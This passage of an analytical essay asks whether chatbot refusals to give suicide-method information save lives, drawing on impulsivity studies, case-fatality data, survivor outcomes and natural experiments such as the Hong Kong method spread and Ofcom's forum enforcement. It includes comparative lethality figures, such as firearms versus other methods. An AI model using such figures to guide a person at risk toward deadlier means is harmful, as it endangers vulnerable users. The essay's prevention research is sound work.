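Researchers cannot interview people who died, and they disagree about how those people differed from survivors. In Innsbruck, patients who had taken longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, which suggests that slower decisions are more common among those who die. Simon and colleagues expected the opposite. They cited studies in which most deaths appeared impulsive and concluded that their own figure of 24% was probably too low for fatal attempts.

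Investigations of deaths only partly show how long people take to decide. Means Matter reports that a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a break-up, in the previous 24 hours, but their suicidal thoughts may have begun much earlier. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths*, a 2025 study of people who had died by suicide, sorted them into three groups, one of which was impulsive and aggressive and had more acute stress before death. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide*, a 2024 clinical overview, holds that some suicides are impulsive and others long premeditated. Both kinds are probably common, but the proportions are unknown.

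### How long the urge lasts

The interview studies also don't show how long the urge would have lasted if something had stopped the person from acting, and the argument about delay depends on this. When someone decides and acts within ten minutes, the attempt ends the interval being measured. Without the attempt, the urge might have passed in another ten minutes or continued until morning.

Phone surveys come closer to measuring this. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, an app asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to do so at that moment. The app sent five surveys a day, and sometimes sent extra ones every ten minutes for an hour. The participants completed 20,255 surveys.

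Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent was briefer than desire. A person's current intent helped to predict their later intent for two to three hours, while current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. These estimates depend heavily on how often the app asked, because a survey every few hours misses most of the changes in between. Severe desire seemed to last 9.5 hours based only on the surveys spaced hours apart, but 1.4 hours based on the closely spaced ones.

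The study did not record suicide attempts, and Coppersmith and colleagues say it is unknown how these short changes relate to behaviour. Their results also do not suggest that a person who gets through one bad evening is safe, because in their model a period of low intent lasted about 17 hours on average before intent rose again. Most of those rises would not lead to an attempt, but for people like these participants, a delay may have to work many times.

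### When people settle on a method

Researchers know less about how people choose a method than about how quickly they act. *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, a 2021 survey study, calls the process poorly understood. The most useful figures come from *Stability in the choice of method during the period preceding a suicide*, a later Innsbruck study in which Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues asked 130 patients whether the method they had in mind had changed during the crisis. Of these patients, 63.1% had only ever had one method in mind. Another 26.9% used a different method from their first idea, and the remaining tenth presumably considered an alternative but returned to their first.

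People were more likely to stay with one method when the crisis lasted an hour or less. Simon and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same pattern. Of the 149 people who answered, 40 had considered another method. Of those 40, 15% had acted within five minutes, compared with 27% of the other 109, but that difference could be due to chance.

Deisenhammer and colleagues suggest that people in a crisis find it hard to switch to another method, which may help explain why restricting one works. This fits the low rates of substitution after many physical restrictions. However, more than a quarter of the patients did change method within a single crisis, and fewer than half (46.5%) of those who had made several attempts had used the same method every time.

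If most people in a short crisis consider only one method, they must have learned of it before the crisis. *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* (Ram, Mahegowda and Gowdappa, 2016), a study of 109 people in an Indian hospital after a suicide attempt, describes an attempt as the end of a process that may begin when a person first learns about suicide.

### Who could a refusal affect?

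Someone who acts within ten minutes on a method already in mind is unlikely to ask a chatbot about methods, and if they do, the answer probably adds little to what they already intend. A refusal during the crisis is therefore unlikely to prevent many of these deaths.

Someone who plans for weeks may well ask a chatbot about methods, but they also have time to look elsewhere. A refusal hardly hinders them if they can search again the next day. It could still help if the conversation leads to support, or if the other sources are worse. According to the method survey, gathering information is a known sign of high suicidal intent, so people who ask detailed questions may also be among the more persistent.

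A refusal has the most potential to prevent a death when the person asking is within hours of attempting suicide and has not chosen a method. Their intent may soon weaken, and an answer could lead them to choose a method before it does.

The size of this group is uncertain. Nearly half of the first Innsbruck sample acted within ten minutes of their first current thought of suicide, and about 40% of the people in the hospital records had been having suicidal thoughts since at least the day before. That would leave roughly 12% in between, but the figures come from different samples, and some people with older thoughts also choose a method late. ScienceAlert reported on a study in which the time from decision to attempt was mostly either under five minutes or over three hours, which also suggests that few people fall in between. However, 27% of patients in the later Innsbruck study changed method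 during the crisis. A reasonable guess is that between 10% and 30% of attempts involve a choice of method in the last hours. The share could be higher among people who ask a chatbot, because most of those who act within minutes never ask.

The best objection to this division is that people can move between the groups. A teenager who gets a detailed answer in March, with no intention of using it, may have a method in mind when a crisis comes in November. A refusal in March could then prevent a death in November, even if only ten minutes would have passed between the decision and the attempt. This is plausible, since people in short crises mostly seem to use a method they already had in mind. But the refusal would prevent the death only if the teenager also didn't come across the same information during the next eight months.

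### Why short crises favour barriers

A barrier affects people whether or not they ask for information, and it stops someone who decided five minutes ago as well as someone who has planned for a month. It can also delay people much longer than a chatbot's refusal can, and the phone study allows a rough estimate of how much the extra delay matters.

Coppersmith and colleagues' model assumes that the chance of leaving a state is the same from one moment to the next. If severe intent lasts m hours on average, the share of episodes that end during a delay of d hours is

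share ended = 1 − e^(−d/m)

Their full data put m at about three hours for severe intent, and the closely spaced surveys alone put it at 1.2.

| Delay | Share ended if the average is 3 hours | Share ended if the average is 1.2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 3% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 57% |
| 8 hours | 93% | Over 99% |

A refused user who turns to a search engine might be delayed by five minutes, and on these figures severe intent would pass in that time for between 3% and 7% of people. The Israeli soldiers who left their weapons on base were separated from them for a weekend. The percentages are illustrative, because severe intent may subside only to moderate intent or soon return, and people about to make an attempt may not resemble the participants. Under most other assumptions, severe intent would still pass for far more people in eight hours than in five minutes.

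A barrier also still works when a person's intent rises again the following evening, but a chatbot that refuses a second time withholds nothing if the person has already found the information elsewhere.

The calculation counts only the delay a refusal causes, not its effect on what the person does next. Someone choosing a method in the last hours who cannot get details may still make an attempt, using a method they already know about. Whether they are then more likely to survive depends on how deadly that method is compared with the one the chatbot would have described.

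## How much the method decides who survives

How many lives refusals could save by making attempts less deadly depends on how much the risk of death varies between attempts and whether information changes that risk.

### Counting the acts that people survive

Calculating case fatality requires counts of both suicides and non-fatal acts. Death records count the suicides, but non-fatal acts have no equivalent register, so researchers usually use hospital data. *Trends in the incidence and lethality of suicidal acts*, for example, combined US death records with national samples of hospital stays and emergency visits.

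For 2007 to 2014, US records show 309,377 suicides, 1,791,638 non-fatal attempts treated in emergency departments and 1,556,871 that led to a hospital stay:

309,377 ÷ (309,377 + 1,791,638 + 1,556,871) = 8.5%

This figure overestimates the share of all suicidal acts that are fatal. Nearly every suicide is recorded as a death, but people who survive and never seek treatment don't appear in hospital records. The missing acts are therefore almost all non-fatal, and leaving them out makes suicidal acts look deadlier than they are.

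Surveys suggest the error is large. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) gives 48,824 US suicides in 2024 and an estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 or over who reported an attempt that year. Those figures imply a case fatality of about 1.7%. The survey figure is also imperfect, because it counts people rather than acts and depends on what each person regards as an attempt. Even so, the true rate for all acts is probably closer to 2% than to 8.5%.

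Anyone estimating what refusals achieve would overstate deaths about fivefold if they multiplied the number of attempts in a survey of chatbot users by the hospital-based fatality rate of 8.5%.

### Firearms compared with all other methods

About 90% of US suicide attempts with a firearm end in death, compared with less than 5% of attempts by all other methods combined, according to Rutgers Health's *People Who Die by Suicide With a Firearm*. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts the figure for other methods at 4%. Attempts by those methods still kill many thousands of Americans every year, and an average can't predict what will happen to one person.

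Missing survivors inflate the lower figure proportionally more than the higher one. If hospitals saw only half of the people who survived, correcting for this would lower a case fatality of 90% to about 82% and one of 5% to about 2.6%. Better records would therefore increase the relative difference between firearms and other methods.

Case fatality also varies by sex and age. In the 2007 to 2014 records, it was 14.7% for males and 3.3% for females, and it rose from 3.4% at ages 15–24 to 35.4% at 65 and over. Differences in the methods people used explain most of this variation, but not all of it, because the same method also killed men and older people more often.

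The evidence is mixed on whether the people most determined to die choose the deadliest methods. If so, differences in death rates between methods partly reflect how much people wanted to die. A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists several studies that found little relationship between how much people wanted to die and how badly they were hurt, and three that did find one. In a 1985 study of 33 people who had survived a firearm attempt, the most common reason they gave for using a gun was that one was available.

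How determined people are to die probably explains some of the difference in case fatality between methods, but not most of it. If so, a determined person who switches to a less deadly method may be more likely to die than the average person who uses that method, although the switch can still save lives.

### What happens to people who survive

Surviving a suicidal crisis would matter less if most survivors died by suicide soon afterwards. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies that followed people after hospital treatment for self-harm. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) updated that review with 177 papers. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 41 studies of suicide attempts. The table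 shows the share of people who had died by suicide.

| Review | After 1 year | After 5 years | After about 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owens and colleagues | 2% | Not given | 7% |
| Carroll and colleagues | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Demesmaeker and colleagues | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

Carroll and colleagues included self-harm without suicidal intent, which may be why their figures are the lowest. By all of these estimates, more than nine in ten people had not died by suicide a decade later.

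Owens and colleagues were cautious about their result. The typical study of suicide within a year scored only 2.5 on their ten-point quality scale. Some researchers looked for deaths only in local records, which miss people who move away or change their names. British studies found that about 0.5% died by suicide in the first year, far below the figure elsewhere, and the reviewers could not tell whether the difference was real.

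The risk also lasts a long time. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed one group for 37 years and found that suicides continued throughout.

The wish to die often outlasts an attempt, too. Bhaskaran, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Method of Suicide Attempt and Reaction to Survival*, studied 922 people whom psychiatrists had assessed at two Canadian hospitals after an attempt. The psychiatrists judged that 326 were glad to be alive, 335 were ambivalent and 136 still wished to be dead. Within six months, 82 of the 922 returned after another attempt. The odds of returning were nearly three times as high for people who were ambivalent or still wished to be dead as for those who were glad to be alive.

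But another attempt is much more common than a death. In the review by Owens and colleagues, about 16% of people harmed themselves again within a year and survived, while about 2% died by suicide. A person can become suicidal again, even attempt suicide again, and still be alive years later.

Much can depend on surviving the first episode of self-harm. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, identified 78,025 people who first received hospital treatment for self-harm between the ages of 10 and 24. Of these, 366 died by suicide during treatment for that first episode. Among the 77,647 who survived it, 205 died by suicide in the following year. More of them therefore died by suicide in the first episode than in the whole of the next year, even though hospital records leave out people who died before they reached care.

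These studies may underestimate the later suicide risk of the people a refusal could save. They follow people who survived, and those who would have died without some intervention may have been at higher risk to begin with. In the Swedish study, suicide in the following year was most common among people whose first episode involved a method the researchers classed as violent. Survivors in all these studies had also reached a hospital, where many would have received some psychiatric care.

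As a rough calculation, suppose 100 people live who would otherwise have died tonight. If 7% of them die by suicide over the next ten years, 93 of the deaths have been prevented for at least that long. Even if 21% do, 79 have been.

### People stopped at a bridge

Someone who makes no attempt after a refusal is more like a person whom a passer-by or police officer stops in time than like a hospital patient. In the best-known study of such people, published in *Suicide and Life-Threatening Behavior* in 1978, Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped at an American bridge between 1937 and 1971. He found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

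This result is evidence against the claim that a suicidal person will always find another way, and advocates of barriers often cite it. But the 94% doesn't measure the share of lives that the interventions saved. Some of the 515 would have turned back anyway. Others may have lived because of the help they received afterwards, and Seiden would have wrongly counted as alive anyone whose death he failed to trace.

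A chatbot's refusal is also only loosely comparable to an officer's intervention at a bridge. The officer physically stops someone and usually stays until help arrives, and a chatbot that gives a bare refusal does neither. Seiden's study shows that people who survive a crisis often live for many more years, but it doesn't show that a refusal helps them survive it.

### What people believe about the danger

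Chatbots can change what a person believes about how deadly a method is. Earlier research had found only a weak relationship between how much people wanted to die and how dangerous their attempts were. *Classification of suicidal behaviors*, published in 1975, proposed that such beliefs explain this finding, because the relationship is strong when people know enough to judge the likely outcome.

Brown, Henriques, Sosdjan and Beck tested the idea in 2004 with 180 people who had recently attempted suicide. *Psychosocial and Psychiatric Factors Associated with Expected Fatality during Suicide Attempt* describes them as middle-aged city residents on low incomes. The Harvard summary covers 173 of them and reports that 38% had judged the danger of their attempt correctly, 32% had judged it wrongly and 29% had not known whether it was likely to kill them. Across the whole group, intent was only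 weakly related to medical danger, but among people who had judged the danger correctly, stronger intent went with more dangerous attempts.

Yang, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Moderating Effects of Accurate Expectations of Lethality*, found much the same among 370 patients at a South Korean hospital, 34.6% of whom had accurate expectations. The correlation between intent and medical danger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.49 among the accurate patients and a statistically insignificant −0.12 among the rest.

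If knowledge has this effect, it is the most direct way accurate information could increase deaths without increasing attempts. A person who wants to die but misjudges the danger may survive because of the mistake, and an answer that corrects it removes that chance.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they result partly from how the researchers sorted the patients. Yang and colleagues called an expectation accurate when it fell into the same band (low, medium or high) as the actual injury. Their 15-item intent scale includes the question about expected danger, so in the accurate group one part of the intent score matches the injury by definition.

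If every patient had guessed at random and each band were equally common, the correlation between that one question and injury would still be 1 among those who guessed correctly and −0.5 among everyone else. The other 14 items dilute this effect, although answers to several of them probably rise and fall with expected danger.

The Korean patients may have been doing little better than guessing. Given how many injuries fell into each severity band, expectations unrelated to the outcome would have matched it between 28% and 41% of the time, and the observed rate was 34.6%. The scoring is also rather odd, since a patient who had no idea how dangerous the attempt was counted as accurate if the injury turned out to be moderate.

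Neither study could include people who died. People who wanted to die and judged the danger correctly are more likely to have died, so surveys of survivors probably underestimate how common accurate knowledge is. It seems safe to conclude that many people are wrong or unsure about the danger, but the studies give no reliable estimate of how many more would die if they knew how dangerous the method was.

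### Mistakes in both directions

Misjudging a method's danger does not always protect people. According to the Harvard summary, many people who attempt suicide overestimate how likely common methods are to kill. But the summary also describes a 2006 study of 268 people treated for self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, who knew little about how toxic their poison was. Of them, 85% said they had chosen it because it was easily available, and those who took the more toxic poisons did not seem any more serious about dying. Where deadly poisons are close at hand, someone with little wish to die can easily do something fatal.

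Accurate information could save such a person's life. This is probably the best argument against assuming that ignorance is always safer, but we can't tell from the published figures how much weight it deserves, because the 32% of Brown's patients who were wrong include people mistaken in both directions.

A chatbot can correct the more dangerous mistake without comparing methods, by telling anyone that an attempt they expect to survive may kill them or leave them with a lasting injury. It can also say that a person who has already hurt themselves needs emergency care even if they feel well. Supportive withholding can include these warnings, which a bare refusal omits.

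The effect of a change in case fatality alone is easy to calculate. Suppose 100 people attempt suicide whether or not a chatbot answers them, and the answer affects only how deadly their attempts are:

After a direct answer: 100 attempts × 20% = 20 deaths

After a refusal: 100 attempts × 10% = 10 deaths

The refusals prevent ten deaths, although the number of attempts stays the same. This can happen even if they affect only a minority of the group. If a direct answer raises the risk of death from 10% to 60% for 20 people and leaves it at 10% for the other 80, 12 people die in the first group and eight in the second, which again makes 20 deaths.

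Now suppose that ten of those 80 are about to do something much more dangerous than they realise, with a 60% risk of death, and that accurate information would lower their risk to 10%. Direct answers still lead to 20 deaths. Refusals lead to 15, because six of these ten people die along with nine of the other 90, so refusals prevent five deaths instead of ten. With 20 such people, refusals would prevent none. If the chatbot instead withheld the details but gave a warning that stopped the original ten from making an attempt, nine people would die.

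## What happened when method information spread or was suppressed

If some people survive because they misjudge how dangerous a method is, keeping accurate details from them could save lives. But unlike a barrier at a suicide site, which blocks a means for everyone who goes there, a chatbot's refusal closes only one of many sources of information that anyone can copy freely.

### From objects to information

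Some findings from research on restricting physical means concern suicidal people more than the barriers themselves, so they should also apply to restricting information. Many people in a short crisis have only one method in mind, and most who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide. A chatbot's refusal could therefore delay an attempt or make it less deadly, provided the person doesn't find the details elsewhere.

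The size of the effect seen with bridge barriers doesn't apply to chatbot refusals. Deaths at a bridge fall by about 90% after a barrier goes up because the barrier blocks the whole bridge, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves the rest of the internet open. The low rates of method substitution are also easy to misapply, because they measure how often people turn to a different method, and a refused user who opens a search engine is still looking for the same one. Attachment to one method protects people when a barrier blocks it, but it might make a refused user search harder.

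Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot that always declines, and each then tries two other sources that each give the details half the time. Only 25 would fail both times, so 75 would still get the details. If each person tried five other sources, 97 would get them, and if nobody tried any, none would. The result depends on how long people keep looking, which the chatbot's designers can influence only a little.

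To prevent a death, a refusal also has to come before the person learns the details from any source, because nobody can take back information the way an army can take back a weapon.

Whole populations have suddenly begun to hear more, or less, about a suicide method. Two of these natural experiments seem to support opposite conclusions.

### A manual that changed the method

In 1991 a manual that recommended two methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses became a best-seller in the United States. Marzuk and colleagues (1994), in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, compared that year's national death records with those for 1990. Deaths by one recommended method rose by 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other rose by 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. Neither the total number of suicides nor the number by any other method changed.

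Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993) found the same pattern in New York City in the year after publication. Deaths by one recommended method increased substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

The manual seems to have changed how some people died without changing how many died. This fits the displacement objection, since it suggests that most readers of method information would have died anyway. The first increase is far too large to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce an increase like the second about once in 30 years.

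The unchanged total is much weaker evidence. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, at a time when about 31,000 Americans died by suicide each year. Even if all 274 people would otherwise have lived, the total would have risen by less than 1%, which is within ordinary year-to-year variation. The national figures are therefore consistent with either complete substitution or a manual that caused more than 200 additional deaths. New York's figures are smaller still and can't show which happened.

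### A method that spread through the news

In November 1998, Hong Kong newspapers widely covered a suicide by a method that had been very rare there. Within five years, that method was the second most common in both Hong Kong and Taiwan. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *PLoS Medicine*, traced its spread through the region and compared it with the total suicide rate.

| Place | Share of suicides by this method, mid-1990s and 2011 | Total suicide rate as the method spread |
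| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong | 0.4% → 13.4% | Rose from 1998 to 2003 |
| Taiwan | 0.6% → 24.1% | Rose from 2000 to 2006 |
| Japan | 4.9% → 9.7% | Rose among women from 2003, but not among men |
| South Korea | 0.7% → 7.0% | No related rise, but the spread began only after 2007 |
| Singapore | 0.8% → 4.9% | No related rise |

Physical access can't explain the timing, because the product had long been on sale and Chang and colleagues found no sign that it had suddenly become easier to get. News coverage fits the timing better. Hong Kong and Taiwan share a written language, and the first person in Taiwan to die by this method had reportedly read about it on a Hong Kong newspaper's website. The method appeared later in Japan and South Korea, whose languages are different. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* reports that in an earlier Hong Kong study, nearly all the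 survivors interviewed had learned of the method from the press.

Eric Chen's research group reports that Hong Kong's total suicide rate rose from 12.1 per 100,000 in 1997 to 18.6 in 2003. The new method made up about 26% of suicides by 2003, or roughly 4.8 per 100,000. It can therefore account for about three quarters of the increase, so suicides by older methods must also have risen slightly. Liu, Beautrais and colleagues (2007), in the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*, found no matching fall in older methods in Hong Kong or urban Taiwan between 1997 and 2002.

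But Hong Kong was also in economic trouble after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, and some people who used the new method might have died by another if they had never heard of it. Chang and colleagues doubt that the economy is the main explanation, because a recession should increase suicides by every method, and Japan and South Korea went through the same crisis several years before the method spread there.

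### Were the deaths in Taiwan additional?

Taiwan's records are the most detailed and the most disputed. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) found that the total suicide rate rose 63.5%, from 14.8 per 100,000 in 1999 to 24.2 in 2006. The new method accounted for 7.3 of the additional 9.4 deaths per 100,000. However, the total rate had been climbing since 1992, and the rise did not steepen when the method appeared. Thomas and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the method had caused additional deaths or whether people had switched to it from other methods during a rise that was already under way. They thought switching was less likely, because the growth in other methods had levelled off in 1997, two years before the new method took hold.

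Local figures strengthen the case that many of the deaths were additional. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues (2010), also in *PLoS Medicine*, give rates for seven groups of townships, from the most urban to the most rural. The table compares deaths per 100,000 in 1999–2001 and 2005–2007 for the most urban and most rural groups. The last column is the total rate minus the rate for the new method.

| Group | All suicides | The new method | All other methods |
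| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, most urban | 21.3 → 31.5 | 1.3 → 11.4 | 20.0 → 20.1 |
| Men, most rural | 31.4 → 37.8 | 0.7 → 7.3 | 30.7 → 30.5 |
| Women, most urban | 11.1 → 15.1 | 0.2 → 4.2 | 10.9 → 10.9 |
| Women, most rural | 14.3 → 17.3 | 0.2 → 3.0 | 14.1 → 14.3 |

The new method spread faster in the cities, but suicide rates by other methods stayed almost level everywhere. If most people who used the new method had switched from another, those other rates should have fallen, and fallen most in the cities. Switching could still explain the table if the underlying suicide rate had risen in each group by almost exactly as much as switching lowered the other rates. For men, that would be a rise of about ten per 100,000 in the cities and seven in the countryside, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

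Evidence from Japan suggests that the Taiwanese result doesn't apply everywhere. Among Japanese men, suicides by other methods fell as the new one spread, which looks like substitution. Chang, Chen and colleagues count 49,738 more deaths by the method across the five places by 2011 than if it had stayed at its earlier level. About two thirds of those deaths were in Japan, where some may have replaced suicides by other methods, so the figure is not a count of additional suicides overall.

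Thomas and colleagues also studied two methods that had spread earlier in England and Wales, with similarly varied results. Between 1919 and 1935, domestic gas suicides among men rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods fell by only 0.9, and the men's total rose by 29%. Between 1975 and 1992, another method spread among both sexes, but the total suicide rate was the same in 1992 as in 1975. The gas figures are a poor guide to the effect of information because more homes probably had gas by 1935, and 1919 came straight after a war that had disturbed suicide rates.

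### Restrictions after the method had spread

Once people in Hong Kong and Taiwan knew about the new method, it was too late to withhold the information, so researchers and officials tried restricting the product instead. For a year from July 2006, large shops in one Hong Kong district moved it from open shelves to locked storage. Customers had to ask an assistant for it and waited about ten minutes on average. Yip, Law and colleagues (2010), in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, report that deaths by the method fell from 21 to 10, while in a neighbouring district without the restriction they rose from 16 to 23.

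The district's total number of suicides fell from 88 to 60. Suicides by methods the shops had not restricted fell from 67 to 50, accounting for 17 of the 28 fewer deaths, so Yip and colleagues' own table doesn't support their view that the restriction was the main cause of the drop. The figures show no sign of substitution, but something other than the restriction, perhaps only chance, was probably lowering suicides in the district that year.

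New Taipei City tried the same measure on a much larger population in May 2012. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *PLOS ONE*, report that deaths by the method fell by 37%, or by 30% after allowing for existing trends, and that deaths by other methods did not rise to compensate. They estimate that the restriction saved 91 lives in 20 months (interval 55 to 128).

The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on what would have happened without the restriction. In neighbouring Taipei City, which had no restriction, deaths by the method also fell by more than a quarter, although Chen and colleagues did not find that decline statistically significant. If New Taipei would otherwise have followed Taipei City's trend, the restriction saved about 38 lives. If it would have followed the trend in Kaohsiung, a more distant city with a smaller decline, the restriction saved about 105. Some Taipei City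 residents may also have shopped in New Taipei, in which case the restriction helped them too and 38 is too low.

These experiments are encouraging for defenders of refusals because fewer people died even though a person could get around the restriction with a short walk. Many small shops in New Taipei ignored it, and some people already had the product at home. But customers also had to speak to an assistant, whereas someone looking for information online doesn't have to speak to anyone.

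### Why the two results differ

The American and East Asian results may conflict less than they seem to. The method that grew most in the United States had accounted for only about 1% of suicides, so even a large increase could barely change the national total. In Taiwan, the new method came to account for about a quarter of suicides. A small effect on total deaths would therefore be detectable in Taiwan but not in the United States.

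The manual and the news coverage also had different audiences. People had to seek out and buy the manual, and many who used its advice may already have decided to die. News coverage reached people who were not looking for a method. It introduced a new one to some who were in a crisis, or would be later, and had no method in mind that they were willing to use.

Chatbot users who ask about methods are like the manual's readers in that they sought the information out. If the comparison holds, refusals would prevent fewer deaths than the Taiwanese figures suggest. But asking a chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a book, and some users may ask on impulse, before they have decided on anything. The American figures also don't show that the manual's readers would have died without it.

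The effect on total deaths also depends on the lethality of the methods people would otherwise have used. This could explain why the results for Japanese men and women differed, but death records alone can't confirm it.

All these studies use ecological data, meaning figures for whole populations instead of individuals. They can show that deaths by a method rose after a book or news story appeared, but not whether the people who died had read it or what they would have done without it. Marzuk and colleagues say their figures support the idea that the manual influenced the choice of method but "cannot conclusively prove" it. The official East Asian statistics had no separate code for the new method, so researchers used a broader category. In Japan, that category also included a surge of deaths by another method between 2008 and 2010.

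The evidence also has a selection problem, because researchers write papers about methods that spread, and there is nothing to study when newspaper coverage of a method has no effect. Chang, Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by including Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, where the new method never became common, but the records from those countries are incomplete. A typical news story or web page about a method probably has much less effect than the coverage in Hong Kong did.

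### Guidelines for the press

The classic test of whether less publicity reduces a suicide method's use took place in Vienna, where suicides on the subway had been increasing since 1984 amid sensational coverage. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave journalists guidelines and urged them to report such deaths less prominently or not at all. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck's *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* found that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year. The count fell from 19 to 3, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a 2024 review.

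Part of the fall would be expected anyway, since organisations tend to act when numbers are unusually high. But the numbers stayed low for years, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. National figures also give some support for an effect. Austria had an estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (interval 13 to 149), and the reduction was clearest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

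The evidence for the newspapers' role is weaker. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr (2023) point out in *News for life* that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck relied on their impressions of how the coverage had changed and never measured it systematically. Clusters of subway suicides also showed no significant association with media reports, according to the railway review. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* identifies Vienna as the only place where researchers have tested press guidance at a single site.

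Later tests elsewhere have had less impressive results. In 2009, Canada's psychiatric association issued guidelines for reporting on suicide. In *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*, Sinyor, Kiss and colleagues compared 988 articles from before and after the guidelines. Newspapers described methods less often, and messages of hope became four times as common, but the number of suicides in Ontario did not change. Sinyor and colleagues suggest that too few journalists had adopted the guidelines. That may be right, but the result is also consistent with guidelines having little effect on deaths.

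In Germany, Arendt and colleagues invited 63 newsrooms to an online training course in 2019, and 22 took part. They estimated that the course prevented 17 suicides over the following year in the five states where the participating local papers were based. They are rightly very cautious about this figure. The trained newsrooms did not improve significantly more than the others, except that they had fewer days with a burst of articles naming methods or places. In another of the paper's tests, the gap in suicides between the remaining states and these five widened by 32 a month. A short video shown to 22 newsrooms could hardly have caused that, so other differences between the states probably contributed.

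*A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (Mestas, 2023) analyzed 14,638 articles from across a century. The suicide rate tended to rise in years with a lot of low-quality reporting. The relationship may run partly the other way, since more suicides give newspapers more to report.

Even the Vienna result is only loosely relevant to refusals. People in Vienna already knew about the subway, so if the guidelines worked, they did so by making the method less prominent and therefore less likely to occur to people who hadn't been thinking of it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a method has already thought of it. Guidelines also ask journalists to write about recovery and where to find help, so any benefit may come partly from this added content, which makes them closer to supportive withholding than to a bare refusal.

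### Laws against suicide content online

Some governments have made it an offence to distribute suicide-related material. Australia's law took effect on 6 January 2006, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Commonwealth Criminal Offences*. It covers people who use the phone or internet to access or share material that counsels or incites suicide, if they intend someone to use it for that purpose (AustLII's *Criminal Code Act 1995* reproduces the wording). The intent requirement protects researchers and journalists, but it also leaves a good deal of factual material outside the law's scope.

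The law left people an obvious alternative in offline sources. A Parliament of Australia committee examining the bill noted that a person in New South Wales could lawfully borrow a text from a library to pass to a dying relative, but would commit an offence by downloading the same text for the same purpose. Australian states have since legalised assisted dying, and doctors who discuss it with eligible patients by phone or video may be committing the 2006 offences, according to Go Gentle Australia's *Outdated federal law threatens VAD access*.

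No published study seems to have evaluated whether the Australian law reduced deaths. Opponents argued at the time that online information could not be doing much harm, because the country's suicide rate had fallen as internet access spread. This argument is weak, because the rate might have fallen further without that information. South Korea has banned the online distribution of information that encourages suicide, including details of methods, since 2019, but no study appears to have measured the effect on deaths there either.

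The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom act against websites. In April 2025, Ofcom began investigating a suicide discussion forum. The forum had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK, according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026). Bereaved families put the number at 164 or more (Molly Rose Foundation, *Ofcom fines online suicide forum*). Both figures count people with some link to the forum, some of whom might have died without it.

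Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), a case record that the regulator has kept updating, shows how hard it is to close a source when its provider resists. On 1 July 2025 the forum blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, but at first its landing page told them how to get round the block. In November the charity Samaritans found that UK users could still reach the forum through a copy at another address. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 after finding that registered UK users could still get in without any special software.

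Ofcom then prepared to ask a court to make other companies cut off the forum. But by July, Ofcom had said it could take no further legal action because the forum was now blocking most UK users (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). People could still reach the forum through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A Samaritans director told LBC that harmful material often moves elsewhere online.

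Ofcom says, plausibly, that the forum's block made UK users less likely to see harmful content, but it has published nothing on deaths. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes complaints from the Act's supporters that it has made no real difference. That verdict is premature for suicide, because nobody has yet compared deaths before and after the block.

The block could make a useful natural experiment, since its date is public and it applied to only one country. Researchers would learn more from coroners' records of deaths linked to the forum than from the national total, and they should also check whether the people who died after July 2025 had found the same information elsewhere. About 7,000 people die by suicide in the UK each year, so even if all 164 deaths had fallen in a single year and the block had prevented every one, the total would have dropped by only about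 2%.

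## What people who searched for methods went on to do

Unlike national totals, coroners' records can show what a person looked up before they died. In the UK, police may examine a phone or computer after a suspected suicide and tell the coroner about any searches for methods. Researchers have used these records and hospital interviews to estimate how often people look up a method and then use it.

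### What investigators found after a death

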